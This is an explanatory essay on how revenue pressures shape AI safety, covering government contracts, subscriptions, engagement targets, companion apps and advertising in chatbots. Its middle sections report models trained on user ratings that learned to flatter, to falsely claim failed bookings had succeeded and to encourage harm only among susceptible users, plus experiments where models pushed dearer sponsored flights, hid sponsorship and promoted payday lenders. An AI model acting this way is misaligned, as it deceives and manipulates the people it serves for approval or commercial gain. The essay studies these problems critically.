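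The disagreement became public in February 2026, when President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government declared the company a supply-chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down.

The government had used two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*,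 26 October 2026).

The Washington judges accepted that the department had reason to fear Anthropic might change Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the department considered part of the contract (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Developers retrain their models regularly, which lets them fix dangerous behaviour after a sale. But to a customer that rejects the developer's limits, this control makes the developer an unreliable supplier.

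Anthropic's public accounts don't isolate the effect on its sales. The full value of the contract equals about 0.6% of the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The company earned more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, so any loss was small beside its growth, though it may still have been large in dollars. A manufacturer that does some Pentagon work might stop using Claude throughout its business to avoid managing two AI systems, and that decision would look like any other lost sale in the accounts.

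The government can also punish a supplier in ways that a private customer can't. In its S-1, Anthropic warns investors that criticism from powerful politicians could lead to investigations, selective use of regulations, and worse treatment in government contracting and in visa decisions for its staff. It says it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy anyway.

### Delayed and limited releases

A developer can also withhold a model from customers who would pay for it, as Anthropic does with Mythos. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. The model may have been unfinished or too expensive to sell, so the disclosure doesn't show that safety concerns delayed its release. In the same month, OpenAI said it had paused some work on training new models so that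 it could deal with safety concerns, while Anthropic saw no need to do the same.

Neither company put a dollar figure on these decisions, but the potential cost can be roughly estimated. If a new model would raise Anthropic's annual revenue run rate of about $80 billion by 5%, each month of delay would cost about $330 million in sales. The loss of profit would be smaller, because Anthropic could use the computing power to serve customers of its other models. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a rival during the delay and stayed there.

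Anthropic's sales for the summer of 2026 can't settle the matter, because customers were avoiding Fable 5 over data retention while rivals' models were competing strongly. Headlines linked by TechRadar show that the US government also ordered Anthropic to temporarily block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 during the same period.

A limited release isn't always a sacrifice either. Forrester puts the price of Mythos Preview at more than twice that of the later Fable 5, so a developer can charge high prices to a small group of approved customers. It may also be short of computing power and have to limit sales anyway. A developer that cites safety as its reason for a limited release may be giving only some of its reasons.

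### When developers give way

The banks accepted that someone should look for attacks, but they wanted to hold the data and review it themselves. Anthropic could meet that demand by moving the data and the review while keeping the monitoring. The Defense Department, by contrast, objected to the limits on how it could use Claude. Anthropic could not have let the department use Claude for every lawful purpose while also ruling out fully autonomous weapons, no matter where Claude ran or who read its logs.

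Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 about its new safeguards, along with every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Losing a large share of such customers would also have cost it far more than losing one $200 million contract. Both groups of customers could turn to rivals, but many other businesses shared the banks' demand.

Revenue alone probably doesn't explain the outcome. Anthropic had said publicly that the two military limits were a matter of principle, and it might have lost the trust of staff and of customers who chose it for its caution if it had dropped them. Its leaders may also believe in those limits. Two disputes at one company are too few to separate these causes.

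Customers are most likely to get a weaker safeguard when many of them dislike it, the people it protects are not customers, and a rival offers a good model without it. A biology classifier's sensitivity could easily meet all three conditions. A developer can also lower it without rewriting a contract or announcing anything, whereas businesses noticed the 30-day rule as soon as they had to turn on data retention to use Fable 5.

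## Subscriptions, free users and the pull of engagement

Unlike the banks, consumers can't negotiate safeguards with a developer. They can subscribe or cancel, choose whether to come back the next day, and rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers record all of this and use some of it in training, so consumers' habits can change how a model behaves even if nobody asked for the change.

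### What a flat fee rewards

OpenAI began charging for ChatGPT because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explains in a BG2Pod podcast interview, *ChatGPT* (2026), that the company meant the chatbot to be a free demo lasting a month, and added subscriptions as a fair way to turn some people away. Computing power is still scarce, and every reply uses some, but subscribers pay a flat fee. Turley compares unlimited plans to unlimited electricity.

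Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each reply costs the developer 1 cent. The costs and cancellation rates here are invented.

| | Light subscriber | Heavy subscriber |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies per month | 100 | 3,000 |
| Cost to the developer | $1 | $30 |
| Left from the $20 fee | $19 | –$10 |
| Chance of cancelling each month | 10% | 2% |
| Average length of subscription | 10 months | 50 months |
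| Total over that time | $190 | –$500 |

Heavy subscribers are more loyal, but the developer loses money on them every month. It would rather have customers who use the product briefly, but often enough to keep paying. If a new version of the model cut light subscribers' monthly cancellations from 10% to 8%, each would stay for an average of 12.5 months instead of 10 and bring in $47.50 more.

Engagement means how often and how long people use a product. A flat fee rewards developers for frequent use but penalises them for long sessions, unless they cap heavy use. It also lets them use flattery to keep customers at little extra cost, because praising an essay takes about as much computing power as criticising it.

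A May 2026 change to ChatGPT fits this pattern. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the new default model asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice, but draws more on their past chats, files and email. Asking fewer questions saves computing power as well as the user's time. A chatbot that knows someone's history is harder to leave for a rival. Turley credits personalisation with bringing people back.

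### Why free users matter

About 95% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing in April 2026. With the same invented figures, a free user who gets 30 replies a month costs the developer 30 cents. If 0.5% of free users became light subscribers each month, the future income from them would be worth 95 cents per free user. The developer would break even at 0.16%.

Free users also rate replies, recommend the product to friends and give advertisers an audience. Turley says that revenue and retention (the share of users who keep coming back) rose when OpenAI gave everyone a model as good as GPT-4, which it had previously kept for subscribers.

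Free users have no subscription to cancel and can switch to another free chatbot in a minute, so the developer has to keep pleasing them. OpenAI missed its target of reaching a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and has a continuing problem with subscriber losses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### From a usage target to a model's behaviour

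The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The article reports that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that some colleagues asked Turley why that mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

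Such a measure can influence a model when the company uses it to choose which version to release. In an A/B test, the company gives a candidate version to a small group of users and compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. If it picks the version that brings people back most often, it may unintentionally release a more flattering one.

User ratings can also enter training directly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score usually combines several signals, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the reply.

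Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. The honest reply scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.74, if approval makes up 20% of the total, but the flattering reply scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70, if approval makes up 50%. Once approval counts for more than a third, the flattering reply scores higher and training produces sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

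In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small Meta model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model already had safety training, and other language models played the users.

| Setting | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- |
| Therapy-style conversations | Encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted to hear it |
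| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Say that a failed booking had gone through |
| Advice on a risky choice | Leave out the dangers so that the user would go ahead |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user could be won over in these ways. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by making only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. As with Fable 5's false alarms, a low overall rate can hide a serious problem for a small group of users.

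The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's test scores. Filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of travelling.

No real people took part, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial training. It does show that a developer who checks only averages could miss the problem. The groups at risk may be much smaller than 2%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people.

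### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself, but together they weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

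Four kinds of checks failed to stop the release:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Good, but mostly about deliberate misuse |
| A/B test | Users liked the new version and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said the model felt slightly off |

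According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the staff who shaped ChatGPT's tone had noticed that a version of it flattered users and was too prone to prolonging conversations. OpenAI released that version anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well to it.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week. Users complained almost immediately. When one user jokingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

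But the version OpenAI restored flattered people too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, including the restored one. OpenAI kept it as the default because it didn't want to lose the improvements in maths, science and coding. Users forced the company to remove the most obvious flattery within days, but a milder kind remained until August. Customers seem to punish flattery when it is absurd enough to share as a joke, and the milder kind may be more dangerous because people believe it.

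OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, before it had any commercial sales, so its customers can't have been the reason. The tests are probably cheap, but acting on a bad result costs a developer much more, because it means delaying a release or choosing a version that fewer people come back to.

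### Growth targets and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI made that kind of choice in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers, the company reversed its decision to withdraw GPT-4o, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

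Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that making ChatGPT less sycophantic reduced engagement. Its author discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, but the New York Times also found worries about engagement inside OpenAI. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

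In December Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that he asked for "better use of user signals", which include the one-click ratings that had contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. A person who worked on GPT-4o told them that training on this feedback had produced a "wow" rise in daily users.

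This doesn't prove that OpenAI traded safety for growth. The company believed it had dealt with the worst effects of training on ratings, and its GPT-5.2 model, released that month, reportedly handled conversations about self-harm better. A developer can also win users with faster or more accurate answers. But OpenAI had learned that training on ratings could bring many people back, and it returned to that method when a competitor threatened its lead.

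OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day (OpenAI, 2026). More than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep it, and one woman told the BBC she had wept over the "death" of her AI husband (Small, 2026). Others tried to build their own copies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

If that 0.1% referred to 800 million people, about 800,000 were still using GPT-4o. If each had paid $20 a month and then cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $16 million a month. The real loss was probably much smaller, since many would have stayed. OpenAI had used their feedback to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer, and customers could choose a friendlier tone. Lawsuits over GPT-4o gave the company another reason to withdraw it. But it kept selling the API version at the time, so other companies could still build products on the model.

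### How people respond to sycophantic models

Experiments since then confirm that people tend to like sycophantic replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

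Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an AI's verdict on it. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares those who got a sycophantic model with those who got one that disagreed with them.

| Difference with the sycophantic model | Imagined quarrel | Real conflict |
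| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

A developer that trained on these ratings would make its model more sycophantic, even though this might leave the other person in the quarrel, who is often not a customer, worse off. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy.

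But the comparison may exaggerate people's taste for flattery. In the experiment on real conflicts, the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some participants may have preferred a friendly chatbot to a hostile one.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a fairer comparison, a neutral chatbot that offered several points of view. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day or used none. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, a small difference. They spent no less time with other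 people.

In a separate test, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often cited objective advice.

Nearly half of the participants chose something else, so a developer could sell honesty to a large minority. It would still need a default for people who never open the settings, and a return-rate target would favour the majority's choice. Neither study measured whether people came back or paid. OpenAI's A/B test measured daily returns, but the company hasn't published the figures.

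### Companion apps and dependence

Companion apps sell users a relationship with a chatbot. Character.AI, for example, lets people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners or characters they create themselves. *AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) cites an estimate of 20–28 million monthly users in August 2025, about 53% of them under 25. A bank can stop its chatbot from flattering customers and still have the product it wanted, but a companion app that made its users less attached would be removing part of what they pay for.

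OpenAI faced this problem as a supplier before ChatGPT existed. Replika, an app for creating AI friends, ran on OpenAI's models through the API and grew quickly during the pandemic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression or suicidal thoughts. Some OpenAI staff wanted to stop supplying Replika, while others thought adults should decide for themselves. The two companies eventually parted, and in 2021 OpenAI banned customers from using its tools for adult content.

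That decision gave up revenue, though the amount isn't public. The supplier's incentive also differs from the app's, because a supplier that bills by the amount of text earns more the longer a user talks, while an app that charges a flat fee loses money on someone who talks all night. By December 2025 OpenAI was planning to offer adults erotic conversations in ChatGPT itself.

In the longest recent study of dependence, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it at follow-up, and later relied on it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being, mostly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person.

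Loneliness may have led people to the app. The second survey measured use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so it can't establish which came first, and almost two thirds of the original participants didn't return. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has a similar limit. It randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use, and the assignment made no significant difference. According to the summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent.

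Turley says he would judge success entirely by long-term retention, because if people still come back after three months, the product must be solving their problems. Retention is a better target than a thumbs-up given seconds after a compliment. But some of Character.AI's users came back for a year and were doing slightly worse than those who used it less, so retention alone doesn't show whether customers find a product useful or have trouble stopping.

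### OpenAI's reply and how to check it

OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a good sign. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it had worked with more than 90 physicians on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. It also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes satisfied users will subscribe "for the long haul".

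The statement about time is believable for subscribers, because their extra hours cost OpenAI money. It is less convincing for free users who see ads, since longer conversations have room for more ads. It also doesn't resolve the concern about return visits, the measure on which the sycophantic GPT-4o update did well.

Outside usage data can't settle the question. Digiday's *Why OpenAI's ad business is still a work in progress* cites estimates from the research firm Apptopia that the average daily user spent 25.2 minutes a day on ChatGPT in early March 2026 and 20.6 minutes by 11 May. The drop would fit OpenAI's stated aim if answers were getting quicker and better, but it would also occur if people were losing interest or doing more of their work with a rival's model.

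OpenAI's records of which versions it released would be much better evidence. Suppose it tested 20 candidate updates in a year, and the version with the higher return rate was more sycophantic in six cases. Only those six would be informative, because in the other 14 the company could pick the same version whatever it cared about most. If it chose the less sycophantic version in five or six of them, its statement would deserve a good deal of trust. An independent auditor would also want to know how much weight user ratings carry in training and whether managers' bonuses depend on daily users.

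A six-month experiment could test OpenAI's further claim that its goals match its users'. The company could give a random group of subscribers a less flattering model, then compare their well-being and renewals with other subscribers'. If well-being improved and renewals held steady, reducing sycophancy would cost little beyond the engineering. If well-being improved but monthly cancellations rose from 10% to 11%, each light subscriber in the earlier example would bring in about $17 less. With ten million such subscribers, the company would have to give up roughly $170 million to benefit its users.

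## Advertising in AI assistants

Advertising lets a developer earn money from people who never subscribe, but it also makes advertisers its customers, and their interests can differ from users'. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay from the Canadian technology-law clinic CIPPIC, warns that a developer funded by ads will shift from improving its product for users to optimising its users for advertisers. How far that happens, and how it affects safety spending, depends on what advertisers reward, which could be longer use, answers that favour sponsors, or conversations that won't embarrass a brand.

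### From a question to an ad

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, users on the Free plan may see ads. Users on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US, may also see them, but more expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI also checks that a conversation isn't about an excluded subject before showing ads.

The ad system then looks for ads that fit. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, it uses the conversation, the text of each ad, the page the ad links to, and "context hints" in which advertisers describe relevant conversations. If the man has left personalisation on, it can also use his past chats. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that works out what a user wants over several messages.

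The ads that fit compete in a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". OpenAI doesn't publish its formula, but such auctions usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. The figures here are invented.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tent shop | $4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Luggage brand | $5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Hotel chain | $3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The tent shop wins despite its lower bid. It pays about $3.13 per click, the lowest bid that would have matched the luggage brand's score (2.5 ÷ 0.8). The luggage brand would have had to bid more than $6.40 to win.

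A shop's ad appears below ChatGPT's reply with a label, the shop's name and a picture. The shop later learns how many people saw or clicked its ads, but not what they were discussing.

OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter its answers. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the ad, but the ad system has access to ChatGPT's replies, so the answer influences the ad. This separation stops advertisers from buying better reviews, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI from choosing between two versions of the model partly by how much ad revenue each brought in. Users have to rely on the company's promise that it optimises answers for helpfulness.

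### Growth after a "last resort"

In 2024 Sam Altman called ads "a last resort" (Growl, *ChatGPT Ads Are Coming*). He also described the combination of advertising and AI as "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). The same article cites internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. In December 2025 OpenAI paused its advertising plans to concentrate on improving ChatGPT (PPC Land, *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*). It began showing ads in the US on 9 February 2026.

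Within about six weeks, ad revenue had reportedly reached a run rate of $100 million. In May OpenAI let businesses buy ads without going through its sales staff and pay only for clicks (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By 31 August the run rate was $1 billion, and OpenAI had over 1 billion weekly users and tens of thousands of advertisers in more than 40 countries.

OpenAI's ad revenue is at most $1 a year per weekly user. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that the company aims for $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. If revenue had risen steadily since February, OpenAI would have earned about $280 million by the end of August and needed roughly $555 million a month for the rest of the year to reach the 2026 goal, more than six times the August rate. The 2030 goal would require about $100 a year from each of today's users.

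Ads so far cover only a small part of OpenAI's costs, and expected revenue probably influences its decisions more than current revenue does. Other developers have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares several of them, and Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, reports Google's statement about its Gemini app.

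| Developer | Position on ads |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Labelled ads below replies on the Free and Go plans |
| Google | Ads in its AI search products; in January 2026 it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app |
| Meta | May use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads across its platforms |
| Anthropic | No ads beside Claude conversations and no paid influence on replies |
| xAI | Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's answers; its current position is less clear |

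Anthropic's pledge not to run ads costs it little. If it had 100 million free users and earned $1 a year from each, ads would add just over 0.1% to its revenue run rate of about $80 billion. Meta can profit from conversations without showing ads in them, so it has a reason to want people to reveal more about themselves.

### Who sees the ads

Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa worked with Ro Encarnación on a large analysis of who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans, which they discuss in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026). According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the team created 91 simulated accounts that represented people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. It used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

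Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to see ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing ads by 0.98, so a $50,000 difference lowers the odds by almost two thirds, or between about 53% and 72% allowing for rounding in the 0.98 figure. The team found no statistically significant effect of race but warned that its sample was too small to settle the question.

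The cause is unknown. Advertisers might have targeted poorer areas, or the simulated accounts might have had different kinds of conversations. Even if OpenAI treated all free users alike, people who can't afford a more expensive plan would see more ads than people who can. Free users can turn ads off without paying, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation.

The audit collected about three ads per 100 conversations. Ads are much more common when people are shopping. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts in July and got an ad on 25.94% of them.

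### Whether ads reward longer use

OpenAI gains from a free user's longer conversations if the ads earn more than the replies cost. Suppose a reply costs 1 cent, as in the earlier subscription example, users click 1% of the ads they see, and advertisers pay $3 a click. Each ad shown then earns 3 cents on average, so OpenAI breaks even if one reply in three carries an ad.

Few conversations come close to that. At SE Ranking's rate for commercial prompts, ads would earn about 0.8 cents per reply. At three ads per 100 replies, they would earn about 0.1 cents per reply, and OpenAI would lose money on someone who talked for hours about a divorce. These figures suggest that OpenAI would benefit from ads mainly when people are deciding what to buy. It would gain more from someone who asked about tents, boots and hotels on three different days.

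This supports OpenAI's promise in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) not to optimise for time spent. But the protection depends on the cost of computing, which may fall. If a reply cost a tenth of a cent, one ad in every 30 replies would be enough to break even, and prolonging ordinary conversations could become profitable.

Advertising doesn't obviously fund any safety work. It gives OpenAI another reason to keep people coming back, so if flattery helps bring them back, reducing sycophancy would cost OpenAI ad revenue. OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, so it earns no ad revenue directly from them, but the same user may still see ads in a later conversation about something else, such as suitcases.

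### Whether answers favour sponsors

Several experiments have examined what models do when a company asks them to promote its sponsors. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend flights, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. Each model chose between a sponsored flight and a similar one that cost a little over half as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time.

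| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

Developers have since released newer models, so the wide range matters more than any one figure. On average, the models also recommended the sponsored flight to more of the users who seemed well off (64.1%) than of those who seemed poor (48.6%). Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 74% and 27%. The audit of ChatGPT found that poorer users saw more ads, so an ad system could burden poorer users more, while a model told to sell could burden richer ones more.

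A model that did well on one test could do badly on another. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the sponsored flight least often of the models in the table, but when it recommended a sponsored option, it did not disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. When users asked to book a particular airline, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about 90% of the time.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models 53%. The measurement is sensitive to how the answers are graded. An early attempt gave a rate of only 4.7% because the grading model used up its word limit before giving a verdict.

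The sponsored flight cost $1,200–1,500 and the other $500–700, so a traveller who followed bad advice lost about $750. At a 10% commission, one of the rates Wu and colleagues tested, the travel company would earn about $135. At a rate of 46.9%, travellers would lose an average of about $350 each, and the company would gain an average of $63 per traveller. But the $135 commission is far more than the $3–5 that OpenAI suggests advertisers bid for a click on a separate ad, so selling the answer itself could be tempting.

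Users can protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table, but most won't know to do this. When users did ask, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten models and from 53% to zero in the other two.

The most worrying result concerned people in financial distress. Maier and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans. The two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of their trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. A computer counted any reply that named a lender or a payday loan, even one that warned against it. The researchers checked 30 random replies and estimated that such miscounting inflated the total by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few for so precise an estimate. Even if none of the 30 was miscounted, the true error rate could be as high as 10%, though the finding would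 still hold at that rate.

None of this shows that ChatGPT's answers favour its advertisers. The experiments put the sponsorship in the model's instructions, while OpenAI says it keeps ads away from the model. The experiments are closer to what a travel site could do with a model it buys through an API. The site pays the developer and earns the commission, while the traveller bears the loss. Training a model to put the traveller first would protect someone who isn't the developer's customer, and it might annoy the site, which is. Agents could make the problem harder to notice, since ads can reach them through the tools they call, the subject of *Ads for Agents* (2026), and a label on such an ad does little good if no person reads it.

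Outsiders could test ChatGPT itself fairly cheaply by putting the same 10,000 shopping questions to ad-free and ad-supported accounts and counting how often the answers to each group recommend a current advertiser. A difference would be strong evidence against OpenAI's promise, but finding none would be weaker evidence for it, because the company could have changed the model for everyone.

### Cleaner surroundings for brands

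Advertisers also care which conversations their ads appear beside. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) lists two kinds of conversation that should carry no ads. "Brand-unsafe" conversations include those about weapons, hacking, terrorism, politics and self-harm. "Sensitive" conversations involve a person's grief, loneliness, serious illness, financial hardship or dependence on ChatGPT. Some advertisers can also supply phrases they want to avoid.

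OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, based on stated age or age prediction. At launch, only logged-in adults could see ads. OpenAI now also describes ads for people who haven't logged in, which it says are suitable for all audiences. A 15-year-old without an account could therefore see one.

The rules on sensitive subjects have changed more. At launch, ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics", according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

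| Month in 2026 | Change to the rules |
| --- | --- |
| April | OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice; sensitive conversations stayed off limits |
| July | It clarified which health and finance advertisers it might approve, and in which markets |
| August | It allowed ads for legal services in the US |
| September | It clarified its right to refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position |
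| November | It gave more detail on where ads can appear |

Approved US advertisers can now promote products and services including health insurance, hospitals, medical tests, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. Ads for debt settlement and credit repair are still banned. A user who asks about typical interest rates on a personal loan might see a lender's ad, but under the rules she should not see one if she adds that she will be evicted on Friday.

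SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts in July. Search Engine Journal points out that these were commercial questions, where the rules allow ads, so the figure doesn't show that the safeguards failed. Checking the safeguards would require testing ChatGPT with the kinds of conversations that OpenAI has promised to protect. If 500 of every 10,000 conversations about loans involved serious hardship and the filter caught 90% of them, the other 50 could still include an ad for a loan.

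Advertisers won't all press for a stricter filter. A supermarket gains nothing from appearing beside a conversation about eviction, but a lender may find some of its most eager customers there. OpenAI's 2026 changes widened the range of conversations and advertisers it can earn money from, but kept the restrictions that protect a supermarket's reputation. A company following its advertisers' interests would make these changes, but so might a cautious company if its first rule had blocked many harmless ads, such as one for a dentist.

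These rules create safety work. OpenAI uses language models and other classifiers to check advertisers, their ads and the pages the ads link to, and sends some cases to human reviewers. It also monitors ads after approval and investigates users' complaints. Most of this work protects people from dangers that advertising creates, such as scams. If OpenAI spent $30 million a year reviewing ads, its safety spending would be higher by that amount, but its users might be no safer than before ChatGPT had ads.

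A program that recognises a suicidal user in order to withhold an ad could also show a helpline or pass the conversation to a more careful model. But withholding the ad is enough to satisfy the advertiser, whether the user is suicidal or asking for help with a weapon. If 2% of potential ad revenue came from sensitive conversations, withholding those ads would cost OpenAI $20 million a year at the August rate and would not require it to improve any answers.

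### The record of social media

Social networks have relied on advertising for much longer than AI assistants have, and economists have studied how it affects what the networks remove. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) models a network that can delete its users' more extreme posts. In the model, an ad-funded network is more likely to moderate than a subscription-funded one, but moderates less aggressively.

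Roughly, an ad-funded network earns money from every person who stays, so it deletes some posts to keep readers but tries not to drive away many of the people who write them. A subscription network can charge its remaining members more for a cleaner site, so it can accept losing more writers. The model also implies that a subscription network always gains from better moderation technology, while an ad-funded one may not. Advertising can therefore lead to more moderation without much investment in accuracy.

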